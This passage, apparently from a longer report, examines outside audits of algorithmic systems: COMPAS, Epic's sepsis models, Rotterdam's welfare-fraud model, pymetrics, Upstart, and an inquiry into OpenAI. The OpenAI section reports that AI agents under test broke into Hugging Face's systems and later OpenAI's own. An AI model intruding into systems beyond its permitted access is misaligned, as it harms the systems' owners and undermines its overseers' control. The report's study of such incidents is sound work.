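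ProPublica published its data and code, so other people could check its audit. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and did not show racial bias. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year data files mistakenly included too many people who had reoffended. This inflated the base rates and the predictive values but did not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend.

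### What the missing formula left open

ProPublica needed only scores and outcomes to calculate the error rates. Its second claim depended on how the score worked. It calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants who were similar in age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. To make that comparison, the reporters had to assume how COMPAS used age, and they sorted people into three age bands.

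Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested that assumption by trying to reconstruct the score. Northpointe's guide gave an equation for the violence score that multiplied age and several other quantities by fixed weights and added the results. If the equation was right, each extra year of age lowered the score by the same amount.

Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score at each age. These scores mostly belonged to people with no criminal history, whose age was almost the only thing that affected their score. The lowest scores fell on a curve rather than the expected straight line. For the general recidivism score, each year of age lowered it by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.033 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

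Rudin and colleagues then subtracted this age effect and tried to predict what remained from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race hardly helped, reducing the typical error of their most accurate method from 0.521 to 0.506. ProPublica's three age bands had probably fitted the curve badly, especially for young people, which could have made some of the effect of age look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race once age and criminal history were taken into account.

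This conclusion weakens ProPublica's 45% figure but does not affect its error rates. Rudin and colleagues dispute the importance of those rates because they found that a simple model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

Without Northpointe's formula, the researchers could not confirm the age curve, which only the company could check, or explain most of what remained of the score after subtracting it. They had the answers to all four questions behind the criminal involvement part of the score, but to none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. One question was how hard it was for the person to find a job above the minimum wage. If such answers carried a lot of weight, the score might depend heavily on poverty, and nobody outside the company and its customers could tell.

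The third open question concerned individual defendants' scores. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible score for violence. A clerk might have mistyped an answer, the software might have miscalculated, or the formula might have produced that score from correct answers. Anyone with the formula and that person's answers could have found out which in minutes.

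Rudin, Wang and Coker report Northpointe's response in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), their reply to critics. The company called the equation in its guide a "clearly informal description" and said it had written the guide for practitioners, not as a technical document. Rudin and colleagues answered that it was an equation, and that practitioners and reporters might well read it as they had. An auditor who relies on a published description therefore needs to know whether the developer claims it is exact.

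The dispute also brought out new information. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe gave the reporters the basics of its formula just before publication, but not the specific calculations. Northpointe later told Rudin and colleagues that COMPAS counted arrests, not charges, and when the researchers redid part of their analysis with arrests, the pattern became clearer. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different outside study, equivant stated that the risk score had six inputs, not the 137 items that researchers often cited. Developers may publicly correct a wrong guess even when they would not have answered the question beforehand.

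Northpointe also maintained that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its variables, logic and scoring. The people being scored did not have that access. In Wisconsin, reports that included their scores had to include a warning that the company's proprietary claims prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighted the factors.

### A hospital tests a published figure

In 2018, Epic Systems released a model for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's electronic record software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic was not yet subject to a federal rule on health model cards, but it gave customers an information sheet with performance figures.

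According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used in the auditing experiments. Here it measures how well the model ranks patients who develop sepsis above those who do not.

Researchers at Michigan's hospital could check the figure without Epic's files because the hospital already ran the model. They had black-box access to it, including its scores, and could compare those scores with outcomes in the patients' medical records. They worked for an organisation that used the system, so they were not independent auditors in the strict sense, but a hospital has little reason to make software it already uses look worse than it is.

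*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, far below the range Epic reported. At an alert threshold that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

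Models often score lower in external validation than in their developers' own tests. Those tests usually cover patients from the same hospitals that supplied the training data and apply the same rules for deciding who was ill. The model may have learned patterns that hold only at those hospitals, such as how quickly one hospital's doctors order blood tests.

Much of the difference between Epic's results and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its test therefore counted it as a success when the model flagged patients whom doctors had already recognised. Michigan used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for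 Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital would do first. It also said that they had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

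This is a fair objection to the 18% and 12% figures, but a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of the cases. Epic partly conceded this when it said that such a setting may miss some patients. The choice of threshold cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC summarises performance at every threshold. Retraining the model on local patients could have changed the AUC.

Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These were patients in the Michigan data who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. The model flagged about 38 stays for each of them, which a hospital might still think worthwhile. An AUC does not measure whether alerts help patients, but a study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found that Epic's warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, according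 to Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

Other researchers also tested the first model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites validations in which its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A comparison of nine hospitals, described by the university in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, also found that accuracy varied by hospital. An audit at one hospital was therefore a poor guide to the model's accuracy at others, which could be higher or lower.

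The Michigan audit also did not establish whether the model had learned to detect signs of illness or only signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. A later Michigan study tested this by using only data available before patients received treatment or medical tests. The model then did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

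Epic released a second model in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work on it began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, which would mean those results did not prompt the project. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Epic said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. The definition dates from 2016, two years before that model's release.

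Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both models on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. This time the developer's figure held up:

| Model and test | AUC |
|---|---|
| First model, Epic's information sheet | 0.76–0.83 |
| First model, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 |
| First model, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 |
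| Second model, Epic's tests at three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second model, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.82–0.92 |

The second model outperformed the first at every site but still produced many false alarms. When each hospital set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. As Epic recommended, the figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Every site had trained the model on its own patients, so the results do not show how it performs without local training. More than 100 organisations were still using the first model in August 2025.

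The choice of sepsis definition still affects measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing the scores to clinicians. For the same visits, its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. An auditor would therefore learn very little from a published AUC of 0.94 unless the vendor also named the definition.

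### How a wrong figure can help

Epic's original claim could be tested because Epic named a measure and gave a range. The Michigan researchers therefore knew what to calculate and could tell that 0.63 was a serious shortfall. If Epic had promised only "accurate early warnings", it could have argued that the results fit. The researchers also knew how Epic had defined sepsis, so they could give a likely reason for the shortfall, and other hospitals could ask whether the same problem affected them.

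COMPAS is a milder example. Northpointe had reported that its score ranked pairs of people correctly 68% of the time. ProPublica got 63.6% using the low, medium and high categories, and 66.4% using the full ten-point scale. Northpointe's study had also cited a rule of thumb that 70% or more indicates satisfactory accuracy, so readers could see that the tool fell short of it.

A figure is much less useful when only some people receive it or there is no lasting record of it. Epic gave its information sheet to customers and answered its critics by saying that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, much as Northpointe had said of its agencies. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees for the second model's figures. A patient's lawyer or a reporter could not have looked up that meeting. If the figures had proved wrong, Epic could also have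 disputed what its employees had said.

### Three ways of obtaining Rotterdam's files

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to look for fraud among its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The consultancy Accenture helped to build it. The model combined 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments, into a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated those with the highest scores, about 1,000 people a year. Some investigations included home visits, and people could lose their benefits over even small errors.

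The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published their audit of the model in March 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, describe how they obtained each part:

| Material | How the reporters got it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code, list of inputs and their importance, performance tests, staff handbook | The city released it in response to their first records request | See what the model used and how well it had done in the city's own tests |
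| Descriptions of the inputs and the model file | The city released them during a further year of negotiation | Calculate a score for any real or invented person |
| Training data, without names or addresses | The city sent it by accident | Compare scores between groups of real recipients |
| A record of which people had committed fraud | The city refused, citing privacy | Nothing: they could not calculate error rates for each group |

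Rotterdam released the training data by accident. The city had refused to share it and sent charts instead, one for each input, but the reporters found the real records in the code behind the charts. Rotterdam confirmed that "this should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. After taking legal and privacy advice, the reporters kept the records for the analysis and decided to delete them after publication.

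The city published none of the material without being asked. The model file came closest to a voluntary disclosure. A city official said that Rotterdam had decided to give the reporters "maximum insight" because it wanted to be open and to learn from others. Other governments had refused similar requests. But the decision followed a formal request and months of sometimes contentious talks, and the reporters' story, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished, describes the access as "negotiated under freedom-of-information laws". It is unclear whether Dutch law would have forced the city to hand over the file.

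### What each file revealed

The documents from the first request already showed serious problems. The city had found that the model was only 50% better than random selection at identifying fraud. In a random sample of recipients, about 21% had broken some rule. If the two figures are comparable, about 32% of the people the model flagged would have broken a rule, and the other 68% would have been investigated despite breaking none. Margaret Mitchell, who proposed model cards, looked at the city's performance chart and called the model "essentially random guessing".

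The training code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often. Rotterdam told the reporters it had never used the script. A reader who saw only the code might have assumed the city had tested for bias. Rotterdam also said that other internal checks had found bias, and that it had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model.

With the model file and the training data, the reporters could measure bias in two ways. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children, to see which groups the model flags more often. They then made two copies of the data, changed one characteristic for everyone in each copy, and compared the scores to see how much of the difference between groups comes from the characteristic itself.

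Parents appeared in the high-risk group almost 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data. When the reporters changed only whether people had a child, that figure fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other ways in which parents differed from people without children. The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. When the reporters changed all the language inputs together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

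The accidental release affected these results. The reporters also ran their tests on synthetic records, and most of the results were similar. But in the simple comparison of men and women, the model flagged men slightly more often when run on the synthetic data. With only the charts and the model file, the reporters might have published the opposite finding about gender. The real records also showed that only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Age was the most important input, so the model had learned its harshest judgments about young people from very few examples.

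Without the fraud records, the reporters in Rotterdam could not answer the largest question, which was whether the model treated women unfairly. A higher rate of flags for women could have been accurate if women committed fraud more often than men. The model was unfair to women by ProPublica's measure if it was wrong about them more often. ProPublica could calculate both error rates and predictive values because Florida's criminal records are public, but the Rotterdam reporters could calculate neither for separate groups. Even with the fraud records, they would have needed to know which people the city had picked at random, because investigators had found many of the others through tips or by targeting particular groups.

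The reporters also had only one version of the model, from 2020 and 2021. The city retrained the model every year, and about 70% of the inputs had stayed the same since 2017–2018. Someone the city investigated in 2018 therefore could not be sure the findings applied to their own score.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had given similar results. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It promised that the new model it was developing would be as transparent as possible, but declined to share details.

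### The audits that nobody could carry out

These three cases show that outsiders can find serious faults without the developer's help, and what they needed to do so. They cannot show how often such audits succeed, because each auditor started where the material was available. ProPublica went to a state with strong records laws. The Michigan researchers worked where the model was already running. Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries, and said it chose Rotterdam because of what the city released, not because the system was especially new.

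Lighthouse's count is valuable because it includes the failures. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, one supplied a model file, and that city deliberately withheld the training data. Most audits that fail at the request stage leave no report, so a reader who counts only published audits will overestimate how much outsiders can learn. Published audits may also make faulty systems seem more common than they are, since a newsroom has less reason to run a story about an algorithm that works. But agencies with the worst systems may be the most likely to refuse, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

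Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US non-profit, spent years asking agencies about Fraudcaster, a tool that looks for fraud in benefit programmes. Many agencies never replied. Some released contracts that required the vendor to test the tool, but when the centre asked for the test results, these agencies refused or said the results were confidential.

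In Michigan, a state system called MiDAS wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, with an error rate of 93%. More than 30 state legislators backed a bill in 2021 to have an independent expert audit its code, but the bill never got out of committee. Most of what lawyers know about the system came from lawsuits. Ten years after the state introduced MiDAS, Tony Paris, an attorney for some of the accused, told Feathers, "I still don't know if we've actually seen the formal algorithm."

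## Audits carried out with the developer's agreement

A developer can also agree to an audit. The auditor may then see the kind of material that Northpointe never gave ProPublica, such as source code and the data behind a model. In return, the company usually negotiates what the auditor may examine and publish. A vendor of hiring tests, a lender and OpenAI have each made such an arrangement, and enough of the terms are public to show what each company shared and withheld.

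### A hiring-test vendor and its own fairness promise

The start-up pymetrics sold employers a screening test of twelve short computer games. The games came from psychological experiments, and players could not win or lose them. To build a model for a job, pymetrics asked the client's best employees in that job, usually 50 to 100 people, to play the games. It then trained the model to distinguish their play from that of a larger pool of past players. Applicants played the same games, and the model typically labeled the top 30% of scores "highly recommended" and the next 20% "recommended".

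Pymetrics promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule before a client used it. It ran each new model on a separate set of past players, usually more than 10,000 people who had stated their sex and race, and calculated the impact ratio at both cut-offs. It published the code for this calculation, so outsiders could check the arithmetic, but they could not tell whether the company ran the test on every model or what it did when a model failed.

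In March 2020, pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University for an audit of that promise and paid the university $104,465. The company was using fairness to set itself apart from competitors. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call this a "cooperative audit" because outsiders did the testing with access that normally only insiders have. They published the paper in 2021 with four pymetrics employees as co-authors. According to a note in the paper, the employees contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results.

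The four auditors received internal manuals, source code and eight notebooks, files that combine code with a record of its output. One notebook was the blank template from which the company's data scientists started each project. Six came from recent work for clients. Pymetrics drew five of these at random, and the sixth was for a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The last notebook came with all the data used to train and test one client's model. The auditors worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics supplied to keep its code and data from leaking. Afterwards they watched a data scientist train and release a model, which helped confirm that the notebooks matched the company's real practice. They still had to assume that pymetrics had given them representative files.

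### What the auditors found

Wilson and colleagues organised the audit around five questions. They first read the code and found that it correctly calculated the impact ratio for the seven groups the EEOC defines, two by sex and five by race or ethnicity. They also found that the models' inputs did not include a player's sex or race, or an obvious stand-in such as a postal code.

Next, the auditors manipulated the client's data to try to trick the system into accepting a biased model. A client might, for example, supply data from only one kind of employee, or have one person play the games 50 times and invent performance records for 50 imaginary workers. The software never treated a biased model as fair. In some attempts it produced a fair model anyway, and in others it could not find one and stopped.

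The company's staff were a more likely point of failure. A data scientist could skip the bias test and still release a model, because the deployment system did not repeat the test. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which one data scientist completed and a second reviewed. A deliberately biased release would therefore have required two people to collude. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable safeguard. Nobody could have discovered the gap or the checklist from the published code.

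The last question concerned missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, and groups often played differently, so the median could have been a poor estimate for some of them. The auditors filled the gaps in several other ways and repeated the bias test. The model still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, higher than either cut-off pymetrics normally used.

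The auditors could not directly check whether the past players in the bias test resembled the people who would apply for a particular job, and the impact ratio depends on who applies. The company's own study of who answered the demographic questions, along with its data on players' countries and clients' occupations, offered some reassurance. The company also said that it retested models on real applicants and withdrew those that failed, but the auditors did not examine that process, so the audit covered models only before release.

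Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, but the result applies only to the standard product as it stood in the summer of 2020.

### Who controlled the pymetrics report

The auditors considered working for free, since payment would raise doubts about their objectivity. They decided against it because that would limit such audits to people who could afford to work unpaid, and because graduate students were doing some of the work. They routed the money through the university as a grant and arranged to receive all of it before they delivered their findings.

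In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their audit report for the company, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues described the payments as "up-front". But the contract split the fee into thirds, due at signing, at the end of April, and within 30 days after the project ended on July 31. The final report was due within 60 days of that end date. The last payment was therefore due after the testing but could arrive before the report. The payment terms did not make the fee depend on the result.

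The auditors also kept their tests secret. The company knew which product the auditors were examining and that they might use artificial data, but not which tests they would run. When the auditors asked for technical help or more data, they did not explain why.

The contract gave pymetrics at least 30 days to read anything the auditors planned to publish. The company could ask them to remove proprietary information. If they found a fault, it could start repairs and have the report mention those repairs. It could not edit the report or block the results. The auditors removed one section from the public version at the company's request, on how pymetrics trained its models. Wilson has published the contract and budget in *Algorithm Audits*, so readers can check these terms.

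The company planned to distribute the report to its clients. The auditors had found no breach of its promise, so it had nothing to fix. But they encouraged the company to publish its studies of whether the games predicted job performance, which it had shown them only in confidence.

### Was the question too narrow?

Before the work began, the auditors agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule, its way of measuring compliance or its list of groups. They also left out combinations of groups, such as Black women.

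Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 white men, 60 of 100 white women, 60 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. It recommends 60% of men and 50% of women, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio between Black and white applicants is also 0.83. The model passes both tests, although it recommends Black women two-thirds as often as applicants in each other group.

The auditors also did not evaluate whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, the question Burrows would ask of any hiring screen. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examines early audits of hiring tools, argues more broadly that algorithms are not guaranteed to make hiring fairer without meaningful standards.

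Wilson and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits and explained them. Employment is tightly regulated, and the regulators had proposed the four-fifths rule. They reported that pymetrics was interested in testing combinations of groups, but that regulators did not recognise them. If the company chose a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations, someone might challenge that choice in court. As computer scientists, they also felt unqualified to judge the psychology behind the games.

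The auditors also argued that an audit needs criteria fixed beforehand, and credited much of their success to pymetrics having already written down testable practices. This is good evidence that a company's own documents can help an audit, although pymetrics showed the most detailed ones only to prospective clients who signed a confidentiality agreement. The reply explains why the question was narrow, but an employer who heard only that pymetrics had "passed" could easily assume that the auditors had tested more than they had.

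### A lender and its critics

Upstart runs a platform through which banks and other institutions make consumer loans. Its AI model predicts whether each applicant will default or repay early, using information about education as well as credit history. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded in a published study that some lenders charged applicants more if they had attended colleges that mainly served Black or Hispanic students. Upstart, one of the lenders in the study, disputed the study. Several senators wrote to the company.

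The group then joined the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, in pressing Upstart for information. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with Upstart and the borrowers' group temporarily settled the matter. The law firm Relman Colfax would monitor the lending model for about two years, with help from specialists in statistics and machine learning. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million, and the firm's fee could not depend on its conclusions. Upstart could dismiss the firm only for good cause, which it had to explain in writing.

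In exchange, the two groups withdrew their request for information and promised not to sue Upstart over lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. They also promised not to disparage a letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau telling Upstart that the bureau planned no action over the model. Upstart admitted no wrongdoing.

Upstart had to supply the data and documents that the monitor, Relman Colfax, needed for its tests. It did not have to reveal source code or details of its algorithms beyond what the monitor considered reasonably necessary. All three parties could comment on each draft, but Relman Colfax made the final decision about its conclusions. It could not publish Upstart's specific results on any test, and the parties were to try to keep the public reports from suggesting that Upstart was legally liable.

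Upstart had changed the model before the testing started. It now grouped colleges by graduates' incomes instead of students' average admission-test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority, so that these colleges had the same average as the others. Relman Colfax tested only the changed model and did not measure the effect of the changes, according to its report *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). The monitorship therefore could not settle whether the original complaint was correct.

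### The disparities in Upstart's lending

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know their customers' race, so the monitor used estimates that Upstart supplied, based on surnames and where people lived. Someone estimated to be equally likely to be Black or white counted as half an applicant in each group. The estimates for Native Americans and people of more than one race were too unreliable to use, so it did not test for disparities affecting them.

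Lending law, like Title VII in hiring, requires a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group to serve a legitimate business need. Even then, the practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. Relman Colfax tested for disparities and searched for alternatives, but it assumed that Upstart could show a legitimate business need for its model.

The monitor compared each group's approval rate without adjusting for creditworthiness. Adjusting could have hidden a disparity, because a lender may be able to use other measures of creditworthiness that predict repayment as well and exclude fewer people. A ratio between groups' approval rates below 0.90 prompted a search for such alternatives. This threshold was stricter than the four-fifths rule used in hiring because an auditor can fairly easily change the inputs to an automated lending model and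 measure the effect.

The ratio of Black applicants' approval rate to white applicants' was below 0.90. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reported a similar result for later periods. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. In the earlier report, Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were too small to trigger a search.

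The firm separately checked whether any single input was a close proxy, or stand-in, for race, national origin, sex or age, and found no evidence of one. Some inputs predicted whether a person was at least 62, but that did not appear to be the main reason they helped the model. The firm could not rule out that the model created proxies by combining inputs.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

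The monitor's search was an experiment that no reader of Upstart's public documents could have carried out, because it required training many versions of the model on the company's data. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Choose a combination of the inputs Upstart already used, and leave out the rest.
2. Adjust the settings that control how the model learns.
3. Train the new version, then measure its accuracy and its approval ratios.
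4. Keep it as a candidate if it reduces the disparity for Black applicants without making the model meaningfully less accurate or creating a serious disparity for another group.

The last condition requires choosing what counts as serious. The firm gave a hypothetical example of a new model that raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any worsening would reject that model, but the monitor would accept it because the ratio for women was still well above 0.90.

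As with the résumé tool, the data did not show how rejected applicants would have performed. If an earlier version of the model had wrongly rejected reliable borrowers, neither the current model nor an alternative could learn that from the data.

In its search, Relman Colfax found a version of the model that would probably have been acceptable and would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. But Upstart had updated its model before the firm finished, so the alternative was out of date. The firm instead recommended that Upstart run similar searches on its current and future models and adopt any suitable alternative it found.

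Secrecy may have caused part of the delay. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes "cumbersome safeguards" for confidential information, which made the testing much slower and more laborious than an internal test or a regulator's confidential one.

### How close is close enough?

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two sides could not agree on when an alternative was accurate enough to adopt.

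Suppose the current model scores 80.0 on a measure of accuracy, and tests suggest that its score in practice could fall between 79 and 81. If a less discriminatory version scores 79.6, the monitor would accept it because that score is within the range expected of the current model.

Upstart preferred to measure the difference between the two models directly. If both models assess the same loans, an unexpected wave of defaults will affect both, so the gap between their scores can be much steadier than either score. If the new version trailed by 0.3 to 0.5 in every test, for example, Upstart could conclude that it was reliably worse and reject it.

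Both calculations can be correct, because the difference of 0.4 may be real but too small for any lender to notice. Relman Colfax thought its tests supported the view that the difference was too small to notice, since it found essentially no difference between the alternative and Upstart's model when it looked only at predictions of default. Some other lenders tolerate a 5% drop in a performance measure before they rebuild a model, and such a lender would struggle to argue that a smaller drop ruled out a fairer model.

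Upstart replied that, unlike an ordinary bank, it depended on money from lenders and investors, who cared a great deal about accurate predictions of both default and early repayment. The auditing firm's own estimates of the commercial effects were mixed. Alternative models could be expected to benefit Upstart directly, but their effects on its lenders and investors could hurt it indirectly. The auditing firm acknowledged that a court might require an alternative to match the original model's accuracy, and that a court or regulator might demand more from Upstart than the firm had recommended.

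The disagreement matters for any lender because developers choose a model for its high score on a particular measure, so nearly any alternative will score slightly lower on it. A lender that accepts only an exact match can run an elaborate search for alternatives before every update and rarely change anything. Relman Colfax warned that such testing could become "window-dressing".

Eighteen months after the firm made its recommendation, the two sides had not agreed, and the monitorship ended in March 2024. Upstart had adopted the threshold of 0.90 for starting a search and now tested for disparities before every update. It had also developed its own technique for finding fairer models, but planned to use it for approval disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not check how well this technique worked. The ratio for Black applicants was confidential, so outsiders could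 not tell whether it was low enough for Upstart to use the technique.

Upstart also proposed a programme to offer lower interest rates in disadvantaged areas. The monitor and the two groups declined to collaborate on or endorse it, and gave no opinion on its merits.

The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) includes closing statements from each side. An Upstart executive said the monitor had confirmed that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities" or use variables that implicate race, national origin, sex or age. This overstated the findings, because the monitor had found pricing disparities, though below its threshold, and had not ruled out proxies formed from combinations of inputs. The Legal Defense Fund's lawyer said the outcome showed a need for more guidance from regulators, which Upstart had joined in requesting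 in the final report.

### The terms of an inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI let outsiders investigate what the agents had done. This was a safety inquiry rather than an audit of a tool that makes decisions about people, but its terms show what a large developer may accept during a serious incident.

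METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out those terms. METR evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out that the records were incomplete.

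The auditors took no payment, in line with METR's usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They used much of it to analyse records too long for three people to read. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts of what the agents had done, including their written reasoning.

The inquiry covered seven agreed questions and a period of less than three weeks that OpenAI defined. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report on the incident before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims.

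OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Such a statement is useful because readers cannot otherwise tell whether a deletion changes the meaning. The investigators also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

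Critics thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They objected that the investigators could not examine why the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern, and could not query the unreleased model most involved in the incident. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. One critic argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite the same people next time. Others welcomed the return visits and considered a limited outside report much better than the company's account alone.

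The investigators described a similar pressure. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. The investigators nevertheless stood by their conclusions, thanked OpenAI for sharing so much and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Their openness about the pressure helps readers judge the report, but they cannot know how it would have differed if OpenAI had had no say in the text.

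### What agreement added and what the companies kept

In all three cases, the outsiders saw things that no existing publication contained:

| Company | What the public had beforehand | What the company opened | What it could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics | Code for calculating impact ratios | Source code, manuals, notebooks from seven client projects and the data for one | Questions about its choice of fairness rule; publication of proprietary details |
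| Upstart | A critical study and the company's reply | Loan data and enough information to train alternative models | Publication of its test results; in practice, any recommendation |
| OpenAI | The company's own statements | More than a thousand complete transcripts and access to staff | Further questions, further visits and publication of non-public information |

The pymetrics auditors learned how staff could bypass the bias test, and Upstart's monitor learned that a fairer model of similar accuracy probably existed. Better model cards would not have replaced the access that led to these findings. A company could describe its review process in a card, but an auditor would still need to see completed checklists. Someone also had to build a fairer model to find out whether one was possible.

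Upstart's case also shows how little a company may risk by refusing a recommendation. Upstart had agreed in writing to adopt whatever the monitor recommended, but the parties had also agreed not to enforce the contract in court, except to keep reports confidential. A court therefore could not enforce Upstart's promise by ordering it to adopt a fairer model. If Upstart broke the promise, the groups could end the agreement and regain their freedom to sue over discrimination, but they would then have to prove their case without relying on the agreement.

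These arrangements probably attract companies that are more open, or under more pressure, than most. A company already selling itself on fairness had good reason to expect to pass a test of that promise, and Upstart faced a possible lawsuit and questions from senators. Relman Colfax suspected that many other companies would not have shared as much. Results from willing companies are therefore a poor guide to how the rest of an industry would perform.

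Even a successful audit by agreement may leave little for the next auditor. The contract between pymetrics and Northeastern University required the auditors to delete the company's data within 24 hours of the project's end, which could be almost two months before they delivered their final report. Deletion protected the people who had played the games. It also meant that the auditors could not later repeat a test on their copy of the records, although pymetrics might have kept its own. The contract's duty of confidentiality ended after three years, but by then the auditors should already have deleted the data.

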